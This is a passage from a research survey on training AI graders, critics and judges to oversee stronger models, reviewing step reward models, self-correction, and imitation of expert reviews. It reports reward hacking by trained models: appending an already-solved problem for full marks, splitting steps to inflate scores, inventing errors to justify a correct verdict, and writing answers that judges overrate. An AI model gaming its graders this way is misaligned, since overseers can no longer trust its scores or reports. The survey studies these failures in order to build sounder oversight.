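with probability at least 1 − δ. The factor C measures how much more often the policy reaches any particular step than the policy that wrote the traces did. Any method that learns from step rewards can use these estimated values instead, so learning from outcomes is harder by at most a power of H.

A power of H can still be large. To keep this bound constant, n has to grow with H³, or eightfold each time the number of steps doubles. The theorem is also less informative for text than for games or robots, where many different histories lead to the same situation. When the situation is the whole text so far, each trace's final step belongs to that trace alone, and C can be enormous. This weakens the guarantees for both kinds of feedback, so the theorem doesn't show that step labels are a waste of money.

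Some newer graders learn without them. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to think about a solution and then predict whether its answer is right. Only the prediction earns a reward, but checking the steps carefully leads to better predictions, so training also improves the checking. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) transfers a language model's ability to find the first error in a solution to a dedicated grader. But in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the Qwen team's grader, which had much more step-level training data, still got the best overall result on ProcessBench, and a grader trained on automatically guessed step labels did very badly.

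### Graders on unfamiliar work

A step grader usually learns from one or two models' solutions, but developers may want to use it on others. ProcessBench tests this with 3,400 solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models. The grader must name the first wrong step or say that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, so it can't score well by approving everything. For example, one grader trained on Math-Shepherd's labels recognized 95% of the flawless Omni-MATH solutions but found the mistake in only 4% of the flawed ones, for an F1 of 7.7. These are some of the other scores:

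| Grader | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd's own grader | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with human labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with combined labels | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

Zheng and colleagues give two reasons why step labels derived from a model's completions transfer badly. The labels measure how well that model can continue from a step, which may not apply to steps it didn't write, and they count a mistaken step as correct if it still leads to the right answer. Human labels transferred better. OpenAI's labelers judged only one model's solutions to MATH problems, but the grader trained on their labels was still useful on olympiad problems and other models' solutions.

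The best grader in the test was o1-mini, a general reasoning model that wasn't specially trained to grade steps. It can work through a critique in writing before it answers, whereas most of the process reward models score each step immediately.

The Qwen team's graders had an advantage here because they had trained on solutions by Qwen2.5-Math models, which also wrote part of the test. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a more demanding test. It uses solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from recent olympiads, most of which ask for proofs or other open-ended answers. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours grading 1,860 steps. A step had to be justified as well as true, and every step derived from a mistake counted as wrong.

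When asked to find the first mistake, the larger Qwen grader scored 37.3, down from 78.3 on ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general model, scored 16.4, down from 61.2. GPT-5 scored highest of the 29 graders, at 69.7. The weaker graders approved nearly every step. The larger Qwen grader approved about 90% of the correct steps but caught only about 22% of the wrong ones, as calculated from the scores that Pandit and colleagues report for judging single steps.

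This drop doesn't measure the effect of unfamiliar writers alone, because the two tests also differ in problem difficulty, writer strength, share of proofs and grading strictness. But it does show that a high ProcessBench score is poor evidence that a grader can check a stronger model's proofs. A grader that gives credit for nearly everything would also do harm in training, because the student would learn little about its mistakes.

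Graders also need new data for new kinds of work. Most existing graders were trained on mathematics or general reasoning, so *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) trained a new one for writing software tests. That grader judged 77.1% of steps correctly on a human-checked set. Grading agents that use tools can also require a neutral label for steps that neither help nor hurt. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models had the most trouble with these steps and often labeled them as positive.

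### Step scores and checkable answers

Despite the early results, reinforcement learning with checkable final answers became the main method for training open reasoning models, especially after DeepSeek-R1. When Setlur and colleagues wrote in 2024, step rewards from automatic labels had improved on outcome rewards by only 1–2%. Comparing a final answer with the known one also takes little compute and is hard to fool. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a step grader is a learned judge, so using one brings back opportunities for cheating that checkable answers had removed. It proposes having programs check each step instead, which works where steps have a formal structure.

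*ScalePRM* (2025) gives examples of such cheating. Some students attempted the given problem and then appended a different, already solved problem, and the grader gave them full marks. Others learned to split simple operations into many small steps. The reward weighted the share of steps judged correct at 40% and the verdict on the whole solution at 60%, so a failed solution with four correct steps out of five would earn 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Splitting the four correct steps into 19 would raise the reward to 0.38, even though the solution would still fail.

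The same paper also found that, after changes to prevent the cheating, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better when trained with a grader that reasons about each step before scoring it than with rewards based on the true answers. The failures therefore depend partly on how developers turn step scores into a reward.

Many recent methods grade both the steps and the outcome. *VeriGate* (2026) combines step scores with an outcome check, and warns against relying mainly on step scores because students can exploit a grader's quirks. In *AgentProcessBench*, choosing among attempts first by outcome and then by step quality improved results for every model that generated them. The outcome check limits how much a student can gain by fooling the step grader, and the step scores help separate sound solutions from those that reach the right answer by luck.

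Proofs, like many legal analyses and scientific diagnoses, have no short final answer to compare with a known one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists legal analysis and scientific diagnosis among the areas where a model trained heavily on mathematics or code rewards may still fail. Training on tasks like these depends on a grader that can follow the reasoning, unless the work can be put into a form that a program can check.

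## Experiments on training critics and judges

Critics and judges put their reasoning into words, unlike step graders, which only have to score each step. A critic explains what is wrong with a piece of work, and a judge scores it or compares it with another. The reasoning they are trained on can come from a stronger model or from the overseer's own attempts that reached the right verdict. In most experiments that compare these sources, overseers do better when trained on their own reasoning. But few of these experiments test imitation of a much stronger critic, and in one that did, it was essential.

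### Learning to correct one's own mistakes

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve problems from MATH. They then told it that its solution might contain an error, without revealing whether it did, and asked it to correct any error. The second answers were much worse than the first, mostly because the model changed right answers into wrong ones.

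The team first tried to teach correction by SFT. They recorded many pairs of attempts by the untrained model and built two training sets. One contained the cases in which the model had corrected itself successfully, as in STaR. The other paired wrong attempts with right attempts at the same problem. The last row of this table is SCoRe, their reinforcement learning method:

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
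|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Wrong attempts paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus pairs of right attempts | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The same model had produced the recorded mistakes before it was trained on the pairs. As training went on, it got better at correcting the untrained model's first attempts but worse at correcting its own new ones. Kumar told VentureBeat (*DeepMind's SCoRe shows LLMs can use their internal knowledge*) that such a model may be able to fix the original model's mistakes but not detect its own.

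An experiment with programs fits this account. After SFT on pairs, Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, up from 47.3%. But when it revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%, while the accuracy of the model trained with SCoRe rose from 52.4% to 64.6%. All the programs in the first test were wrong, so the test didn't require detecting whether a program needed fixing. The contrast may therefore depend as much on detecting mistakes as on whose mistakes they are.

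The second failure was that the trained models barely changed their answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second answer had the same problem. On the training problems, a model can earn the full reward either by correcting its mistakes or by getting the first answer right and repeating it. Only the habit of correcting mistakes helps with new problems, but the reward doesn't favor it.

SCoRe deals with this in two stages. The first rewards only the second answer and penalizes the model if its first answers move away from those of the original model. It therefore can't succeed just by improving its first attempt. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus of

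α × (r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With α = 2, for example, correcting a mistake earns 3 points in total, two right answers earn 2, two wrong answers earn 0, and spoiling a right answer costs 1. On paper, a model could profit from getting the first answer wrong and then fixing it. This doesn't seem to have happened, since SCoRe also had the best first answers in the table. Without the first stage, the gain from the first to the second answer was 2.2 points instead of 4.4, and without the bonus it was 2.6.

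The trained model improved on the untrained one mostly by changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems on which it did this fell by 14.4 percentage points, while the share on which it corrected a wrong answer rose by only 1.2 points.

### Telling right from wrong

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, trained a critic to help a fixed solver. The solver answers a problem, the critic judges whether the answer is right and suggests changes, and the solver revises. The team objects to training critics on a stronger supervisor's critiques because these are expensive and often differ greatly from what the critic itself would write. They still started with some SFT, on critiques by Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct that had led to a correct revision.

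Critics rewarded when the solver's revised answer was right became too cautious. They protected right answers but rarely got wrong ones fixed. Giving a larger reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one made them too aggressive. In each case, the critic got better at recognizing one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at recognizing the other.

But this reward depends on what the solver does next, not on the critic's verdict. The smaller solver gets 66% of GSM8K problems right without help, so a critic that approved every answer, leaving them all unchanged, would score an average of 0.66 points per problem.

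Critique-RL therefore begins by rewarding the critic only when its verdict on the original answer is correct. In a second stage, it rewards right revisions too, while still rewarding correct verdicts and penalizing the critic for moving away from its first-stage policy. These are the results on MATH for solvers and critics with 3 and 7 billion parameters:

| Critic | 3B: final answers right | 3B: verdicts right | 7B: final answers right | 7B: verdicts right |
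|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | – | 45.7% | – |
| SFT on critiques | 44.2% | 66.5% | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| SFT on its own filtered critiques | 44.4% | 67.0% | 54.1% | 69.7% |
| Reinforcement learning for helpfulness (CTRL) | 46.1% | 69.3% | 53.9% | 71.4% |
| Critique-RL | 48.6% | 82.8% | 58.4% | 85.2% |

The 3B solver gets 63.1% of these problems wrong, so a critic that rejected every answer would be right 63.1% of the time. The critic trained by SFT was only 3.4 points more accurate. It still raised the solver's accuracy by 7 points, perhaps because even a poorly founded critique gives the solver a second try. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, the SFT critics made both solvers worse.

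The critics had more trouble with unfamiliar work. In one test, 7B critics judged a reasoning model's answers to TheoremQA, which includes questions on physics and finance. The model got 21.6% of these right by itself. The SFT critic's verdicts were right 24.4% of the time, about what it would have scored by approving everything. The Critique-RL critic reached 51.1%, but it would have scored 78.4% by rejecting everything. The model's final accuracy was 29.8% with the SFT critic and 30.4% with the Critique-RL critic, so the better verdicts brought little practical benefit.

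The SFT critics in these comparisons had copied a small model, so the results don't show what happens when a critic imitates a far stronger one. Xi and colleagues did test one method, SuperCorrect, with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher. On GSM8K, it led to more correct answers than SFT on the small model's critiques (72.8% compared with 69.1%), but fewer correct verdicts (62.2% compared with 76.3%). SuperCorrect also trains the student to prefer the teacher's text to its own, even where its own is just as good. Xi and colleagues think this preference training damaged the verdicts, so imitation may not be the cause.

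### Critics that learn from their own judgments

If a developer already knows which of two answers is better, a judge can learn from its own reasoning in a loop like STaR's. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) create such pairs without human labels. A model answers an instruction, then writes a similar instruction and answers that too. The second answer may be well written, but it serves as the worse one because it responds to a different instruction. The judge, which starts as Llama-3-70B-Instruct, compares the two answers up to 15 times. If any of its verdicts is right, the researchers add one correct judgment and its reasoning to the training data.

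Five rounds of this raised the judge's score on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, from 75.4 to 88.3. The same procedure with pairs that people had ranked reached 87.0. The judge wrote its own reasoning in both cases, and the people supplied only the verdicts. On the test's reasoning questions, however, training on the human rankings worked better, scoring 85.1 in the last round compared with 81.0. Answers to the wrong question probably give a judge little practice at finding mistakes in an argument.

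Finding a mistake in a difficult solution is harder than choosing between two answers, and a model's own critiques may be too poor to learn from. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, found that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct tended to approve flawed solutions without understanding them. Their method, SCRIT, shows it a correct solution first:

1. The model studies a correct solution to the problem and notes the main ideas and likely pitfalls.
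2. It goes through another solution step by step and stops at the first mistake.
3. It corrects the solution from that point on.
4. The same model checks the corrected solution, and the critique is discarded if this check fails.
5. The model trains on the remaining critiques without seeing the correct solution.

The final check removed about half the critiques. It kept 92% of those for grade-school problems but only 27% of those for olympiad problems, so the training data contained fewer examples of the work that is hardest to judge.

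Training with SCRIT raised the average F1 score for locating mistakes from 37.8 to 45.0. Using critiques written without seeing a correct solution raised it only to 38.7. A third method had the model insert mistakes into correct solutions and then critique them, but the inserted mistakes were simple and repetitive, and more of this data eventually made the critic worse at correcting solutions. SCRIT also helped on science problems when the critic was trained only on mathematics. Given a mixture of right and wrong science solutions, the critic reached a correct solution 61.4% of the time, up from 52.8%. It improved much less on the model's own solutions, from 61.7% to 62.9% across mathematics and science.

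This result differs from Kim and colleagues' experiment, where a reasoning model got much worse after training on text it had written with access to a solution. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct did less long, exploratory reasoning to begin with, so it had less to lose. The step-by-step format also makes the critic write out its checks, which may help it reconstruct the information it got from the correct solution.

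Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, applied the basic loop on a much larger scale, using 2.5 million examples of five kinds of evaluation. They chose it over training on a teacher's critiques to avoid the mismatch that DAgger was designed to fix, and over reinforcement learning because it takes less compute. Their 20-billion-parameter judge scored 64.3% on JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, while a 70-billion-parameter judge trained with reinforcement learning scored 60.0%. But their starting model, gpt-oss-20B, already scored 59.4%, so training added about 5 points. Most of the advantage over older judges of similar size may come from a better starting model.

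### Imitating a stronger judge

Several groups report that reinforcement learning produces better judges than imitation. In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that SFT helped judges less on kinds of evaluation where more examples required reasoning. Their judges trained with reinforcement learning consistently did better than those trained with SFT, especially on such examples. *J1* (2025) reports that its judge, trained with reinforcement learning, outperformed judges trained by SFT or on their own reasoning, as well as models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. These models also differed in training data, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of imitation.

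The best evidence on the other side comes from a more controlled experiment in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). In it, gpt-oss-120b scored answers to general instructions from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict those scores, which were treated as correct. Some of the smaller models trained only on the scores. Others first imitated gpt-oss-120b's full reasoning on about 164,000 examples, then trained with reinforcement learning, using a reward that fell with the square of their error.

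The team then used these judges to train other models. Models trained with the score-only judges earned higher and higher rewards from them, while gpt-oss-120b rated their answers lower and lower. Models trained with the reasoning judges scored well with both those judges and gpt-oss-120b. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters was more useful than a score-only judge with 14 billion. Judges that reasoned but had learned only by reinforcement learning did not work as well, and Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the large judge's reasoning was essential. In their main judges, reinforcement learning did little beyond reducing badly formatted output from 5–10% of cases to under 1%, so nearly all of the skill must have come from imitation.

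This is a clear success for imitating a stronger overseer, but the task suits imitation unusually well. The right score is defined as the one gpt-oss-120b would give, so its reasoning shows how that score is produced. By contrast, a proof's validity doesn't depend on how anyone judges it, and a student can check it with its own reasoning. The test also gave the judges the same kinds of instructions as training did. A high score from the large judge doesn't prove that an answer is good, because the models trained this way had learned to write answers that several strong judges overrated.

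Imitation also worked well on a narrower task in *Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding* (2025). Llama3-8B-Instruct learned to copy GPT-4o's assessments of whether a reasoning trace contains the facts a question requires and uses them accurately, with F1 scores of 94.7 and 96.3. The assessments were based on a list of the relevant facts, which presumably left little for the student to guess. The traces also came from the same model before this training, so the student was learning to judge familiar work.

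*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) takes this further by having a judge score the model's latest answers during training. The model learns to predict these scores, but SFT trains it only on the evaluation tokens. Training on whole answers would also have pulled the model toward the judge's preferred style. The method balances high, middling and low scores, because most answers get middling ones and the model would otherwise learn little about the extremes.

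### Scores for work the judge can't check

A judge has to score an answer even when it can't determine whether the answer is right. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that in such cases the score depends on the labels of the training examples that the judge couldn't check either. If 80% of those examples are labeled "correct", the single score that minimizes the loss across them is 0.8, and the judge learns to give that score to new answers it can't check.

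To test this, the team trained reward models based on Llama 2 7B to predict whether answers to factual questions were correct. They measured how unfamiliar each question was by how badly the base model answered it. In two training sets, half of the answers to familiar questions were correct. The answers to unfamiliar questions were all correct in the first set and all wrong in the second. Both reward models could distinguish correct answers from wrong ones on familiar questions. As the questions became less familiar, the scores from the model trained on the first set approached 1 and those from the model trained on the second approached 0, whether or not the answers were correct.

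In ordinary training data, the labels on unfamiliar examples depend on who wrote the answers. Kang and colleagues trained two reward models from Llama 2 7B, one on biographies and plot summaries by GPT-3.5 and the other on Llama's own responses to the same prompts. An automatic fact-checker scored both sets of texts, adding 2 points for each true claim and subtracting 3 for each false one. GPT-3.5 can correctly state many facts that Llama can't, so many of the claims that were unfamiliar to the first reward model were true, and it learned to overrate such claims. Llama's own claims about unfamiliar subjects are usually false, so the second reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores.

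The difference carried over to models trained with these rewards. The share of true claims was:

| Training | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 47% | 45% |
| SFT, then rewards learned from GPT-3.5's texts | 53% | 54% |
| SFT, then rewards learned from Llama's own texts | 64% | 80% |

The last two models made about the same number of true claims, so the improvement came from making fewer false ones. Under this scoring, a claim is worth making only if it is more than 60% likely to be true. A reward model that overrates unfamiliar claims keeps the student from learning this.

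In this direct comparison, training on a stronger model's work produced a worse overseer, even though all the labels were produced the same way. The comparison involved scores for factual claims, not critiques of arguments, but a critic trained mainly on sound expert work that it can't follow could similarly learn to approve whatever it doesn't understand.

### Weak critics for stronger models

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) require only that a weak critic point a stronger model in a useful direction, for example by saying that a condition is missing or that a special case needs checking. The critic must not mislead the model, but it doesn't have to solve the problem, find every error or know whether the answer is right.

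They first tested this without any training. Phi-4-14B answered each question, the much smaller Phi-4-mini criticized the answer, and Phi-4-14B revised it. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%.

Some of the gain probably comes from the chance to revise. The team also reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. With 16 tries per question, Phi-4-14B got at least one right answer on 77.8% of IFEval questions without critiques, 88.0% with these harmful critiques and 90.8% with ordinary ones. On GPQA Diamond, the harmful critiques gave no benefit. The model got 83.8% without critiques, 83.3% with harmful ones and 90.4% with ordinary ones. Harmful critiques seem to matter more when the problem needs careful reasoning.

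To make the improvement permanent, the team combined the critiques with on-policy distillation:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question, and the weak model criticizes each one.
2. The strong model revises each answer with the critique in view.
3. A critique survives only if the revised answer is correct and a second check finds the critique relevant and useful.
4. The strong model trains on the original answer by self-distillation. Its teacher is a copy of itself that sees the critique.
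5. The updated model writes new answers, and the process repeats.

On IFEval, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to as much as 68.7%. In a separate experiment, the team trained Qwen3-4B-Base with critiques from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and tested it on 121 GPQA questions. Accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% after six passes through the data, then fell to 39.3% after ten. The peak is a gain of only about five questions, and the team identified it from the test scores.

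The filter also limits what we can conclude from these results about overseeing work that nobody can check. Step 3 requires correct answers, or at least a reliable way to recognize them, and this check protects the strong model from misleading critiques. A developer who has the answers could also use them directly as rewards.

### Critiques by human experts

According to Tang and colleagues, William Saunders and colleagues trained models on human-written critiques in 2022, and OpenAI's CriticGPT later learned to review code using programs into which people had inserted mistakes. But none of the studies here trains an overseer on expert reasoning that it could not have produced itself and then tests it on new kinds of work. Such a test would need at least two copies of the same model, one trained on the experts' full critiques and the other on its own critiques, filtered by the experts' verdicts.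 Comparing how well the two judge work from a field absent from their training would show whether the first copy had learned anything from the experts' reasoning that it could not have learned from their verdicts.

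## What this implies for overseers trained on expert reasoning

Since nobody seems to have run this comparison, the worry about such overseers rests on an argument assembled from other experiments:

1. For some pieces of work, the expert's review depends on thinking that the overseer can't do.
2. Imitation makes the expert's review more probable whether or not the overseer can do that thinking.
3. On such work, the overseer therefore writes a convincing review whose verdict doesn't depend on whether the work is sound.

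The two premises have good support. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level that experts had checked. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but only 55% for reasons that agreed with the experts'. So even a strong model can't reproduce many expert reviews.

The second premise follows from the way SFT works, as in the example of the four lemmas. Kang and colleagues also showed it by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, and in another they were always B or C. On new questions they couldn't answer, the model trained on the first set spread its guesses evenly over the four letters, and the model trained on the second split its guesses between B and C. A reviewer could similarly learn how often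 experts find a flaw in a certain kind of work, and what they usually object to.

The conclusion extrapolates from multiple-choice answers, which are a single letter, to long reviews, where an overseer has room to work things out. The closest existing test is Dycke and Gurevych's *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025). They had a language model damage the logic in copies of 133 published AI papers, for example by changing a claim to beat certain earlier systems into a claim to beat all existing ones. Other copies received harmless edits, such as a change to British spelling. Twelve reviewing systems then reviewed the originals and the copies. Compared with the harmless edits, the damage had no significant effect on the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive comments or the score.

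Two of the twelve systems used models fine-tuned on peer review data, so the result fits the argument. But it doesn't show that imitation caused the poor performance, because models that were only given instructions did no better. The systems also date from 2025 or earlier, and human annotators often disagreed about whether an edit really made a paper unsound.

### An overseer that guesses on 400 of 1,000 solutions

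Suppose an expert reviews 1,000 solutions, of which 100 are flawed, and flags exactly those 100. An overseer trained to imitate the expert's reviews can check 600 of the solutions, including 60 flawed ones, and judges them all correctly. It can't check the other 400, of which 40 are flawed. It has learned from the reviews that the expert flags about one in ten of these, so it flags 40 of them at random. On average, four of those 40 will be flawed.

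| | The 600 it can check | The 400 it can't | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed solutions flagged | 60 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 64 of 100 |
| Sound solutions passed | 540 of 540 | 324 of 360 | 864 of 900 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 82% | 92.8% |

The overseer misses 36 flaws and raises 36 false alarms. Neither its flag rate nor its style reveals these errors, because it flags 100 solutions, as the expert does, and its reviews read like the expert's. Its 92.8% accuracy doesn't reveal much either, because an overseer that passed everything would score 90%. One that judged the 600 and passed the other 400 without looking would score 96%.

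The table's last column hides the difference between the other two. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that a judge can perform unevenly across a test set, and allows for separate error rates in different parts of it. Here, a developer who knew only the overall rates would expect the overseer to catch 64% of the flaws in hard solutions, but it catches only 10%.

If the overseer instead answers "I can't check this" for the 400, all its remaining verdicts are right, and the expert has to review only those 400 solutions, instead of all 1,000, to find every flaw. Abstaining helps even if the expert has time for only 100 reviews. With the guessing overseer, the expert would naturally recheck its 100 flags, which removes the false alarms but leaves the number of flaws found at 64. With the abstaining overseer, the expert can check 100 of the 400 and find about 10 more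 flaws, for a total of about 70. The roughly 30 flaws that remain are among 300 solutions known to be unchecked, while the guessing overseer's 36 missed flaws are among 900 solutions that it passed.

Teaching an overseer to abstain requires knowing what it can't check. Kang and colleagues replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", and the model learned to abstain more often as new questions became less familiar. When they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on random questions instead, the model abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. Adding modest-sounding reviews to an overseer's training data without matching them to what it can't check would probably fail in the same way. Rewards can also teach a model to abstain. When a right answer earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 3 and abstaining scored 0, the model learned to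 abstain on unfamiliar questions, but when abstaining also lost 3 points, it guessed.

A developer can also look for guesses by having the overseer review the same solution several times. If each review has a 10% chance of flagging a hard solution, eight independent reviews will disagree 57% of the time. Kong and colleagues use this kind of disagreement to choose which proofs experts should label. The method fails if the overseer bases its guess on a superficial feature, such as the proof's length, because it will then make the same guess every time.

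### Producing a review and following one

An overseer may be able to verify a review that it could not have written. For example, an expert may need an afternoon to discover that the proof of Lemma 4 fails when n is even, but the overseer may be able to confirm this in a few lines by trying n = 2. The overseer can then learn something from the expert's reasoning. If an objection rests on a theorem that the overseer doesn't understand, the overseer can probably learn only the wording. The argument above leaves out this difference.

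Evidence is mixed on how well models follow reasoning they couldn't have produced. When gpt-oss-120b reviewed proofs by itself in Kong and colleagues' test, it rejected only 32% of the invalid ones for the right reasons. But when the team had it grade other models' reviews with the expert's analysis in view, it agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time. Such grading may not require much mathematics, though, since a model can often tell whether two reviews make the same objection without knowing whether the objection is correct.

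Li and Goyal (2025) found in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* that models make poor use of a stronger model's reasoning. They gave ten models the first 20% to 80% of a stronger model's trace for math problems that each of them rarely solved on its own. No model then reached the right answer more than 9.2% of the time, and some rejected a correct answer that the trace contained. But the models had to both follow the reasoning and finish the solution, so this test probably underestimates how much they understood.

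The following test would separate an overseer that can't produce a review from one that can't follow it:

1. Take a flawed solution with an expert's review, and a closely matched sound solution to which the same objection doesn't apply.
2. Before any training on reviews, ask the overseer to review the flawed solution several times without help. If it regularly finds the flaw, it can produce the review.
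3. If it can't, show it the expert's objection together with the flawed solution, and ask whether the objection holds. In a separate conversation, ask the same about the sound solution.
4. If it regularly accepts the objection in the first conversation and rejects it in the second, it can follow the review.

For example, the objection "the middle terms don't cancel" is correct for 97 × 102 = 100² − 3 × 2 but incorrect for 98 × 102 = 100² − 2². Because the wording is the same in both cases, an overseer can't judge both correctly by recognizing what a good review sounds like. If it ignores the solution and accepts the objection with probability a, its chance of judging both correctly is a × (1 − a), which is at most 25%.

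Expert reviews add little when the overseer can already write them itself. They are most useful when the overseer can follow a review but couldn't have written it. When the overseer can't follow a review, the developer could leave that review out of the training data or replace it with "I can't check this".

### Is checking easier than producing?

The most common reply to the argument is that an overseer doesn't need to solve a problem to check a solution. That is true of many problems, such as factoring a large number. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how far it holds for language models by having 15 of them judge each other's answers to more than 4,000 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. On easy questions, a model's ability to judge answers depended little on how well it could solve such questions. On questions of medium difficulty,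 models that were better at solving were also better at judging. On the hardest questions, being better at solving improved judging little until a model's solving ability passed a certain level.

Zhou and colleagues also found that strong models' mistakes are harder to detect than those of weak models. Checking therefore seems to lose much of its advantage when a strong model answers hard problems, which is when an overseer would be most useful.

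Kong and colleagues compared how well models write and check proofs on the same 31 doctoral-level problems. Models that were better at writing proofs were also better at rejecting invalid ones for the right reasons (a rank correlation of 0.78 across eleven models). But they also tended to reject more valid proofs, so proving ability correlated only weakly with the combined checking score (0.21). Over the full set of 888 proofs, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid ones, 94 of them because it was too strict, often about steps that mathematicians conventionally leave out.

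Another reply, that verdicts are too short for errors to add up much, addresses the worry about compounding errors but not the worry about guessing. The overseer in the example goes wrong in a single word, "flawed" or "sound", and the length of its review doesn't cause the mistake.

The success of large students with strong teachers is a better reason for optimism. The larger students in Li, Yue and colleagues' experiments learned more from long traces than from short ones, and Liu, Yu and colleagues' judges needed a stronger judge's reasoning to become useful. A more capable overseer can check more of the work. If it could check 900 of the 1,000 solutions, including 90 of the flawed ones, and guessed on the rest as before, it would miss only 9 flaws. But developers will also want it to review stronger models, whose mistakes are harder to find, so the number of solutions it can't check may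 not fall over time.

### Five ways to use expert knowledge

A developer with access to experts can use their time in several ways:

| Method | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate expert reviews | Full reviews written by experts | Confident guesses about work the overseer can't check |
| Reward right verdicts | Expert verdicts only | Right verdicts with invented reasons |
| Have experts correct the overseer's own reviews | Expert time in each round of training | Flaws that the overseer never finds get no reward |
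| Show the expert's review while the overseer writes its own | An overseer that can follow the review | The overseer ignores the review or invents steps that lead to it |
| Reward verdicts on planted flaws | Sound work and realistic flaws | The overseer learns to recognize the planting |

Imitation can also pass on weaknesses that the training data doesn't show. Li and Goyal trained students on correct traces from three teachers, one of which was bad at recovering from misleading passages. Its students were worse at this than the other teachers' students, though reinforcement learning later closed the gap. An overseer needs to be able to recover from misleading passages because the work it reviews may contain them.

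Rewarding only the verdict avoids teaching the overseer to copy the expert's wording, and Xi and colleagues found that such rewards made critics much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But it leaves the overseer's reasons unsupervised. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in a model that DeepSeek trained to review proofs. Experts gave each proof a score s of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the model earned 1 − |s′ − s| for predicting a score of s′. If a proof deserved 0, the model could predict 0, make up an error, and still earn the full reward.

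The DeepSeek team therefore had experts grade the model's reviews and trained a second model to imitate the grading. The reward became

(1 − |s′ − s|) × (grade of the review),

so a made-up error earned nothing even if the score was right. The average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. A developer who measured only the accuracy of the verdicts would have seen no improvement.

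This is close to having experts correct the overseer's own reviews, and the experts' judgments apply to reasoning the overseer can produce. Grading a review is also easier than writing one, according to Shao and colleagues. In the last two rounds of training, they replaced all the human labels with labels from automatic reviews. Each proof received many reviews, which a model then checked.

Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model with two kinds of reward. Rewarding verdicts alone raised its combined score for accepting valid proofs and rejecting invalid ones from 61.5 to 66.4. With rewards that also depended on agreement with the expert's analysis, the score rose to 69.0, a small difference for a test with only 94 proofs. After further changes, including more expert labels and a rule that accepted a proof only if all eight reviews approved it, the system reached 82.1, compared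 with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. So expert reasoning can make a fairly small model into a good overseer, at least when it is used to grade the model's reasoning rather than as text to copy. Some of the test problems may not have been new, although the proofs were.

One of those changes shows how training data can set an overseer's default verdict. The added expert labels were mostly for flawed proofs, and the model went from accepting 66% of valid proofs to accepting 57%. Adding about 1,200 repaired proofs raised the share to 81%.

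Showing the overseer an expert's review as context works only if the overseer uses it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested judges that had to grade answers against a supplied reference answer. When the reference contradicted what the judge had learned in training, the judge often disregarded it, and common changes to the prompt didn't fix this. An expert's review is most valuable when the overseer would otherwise be wrong, which is also when the overseer is most likely to disregard it.

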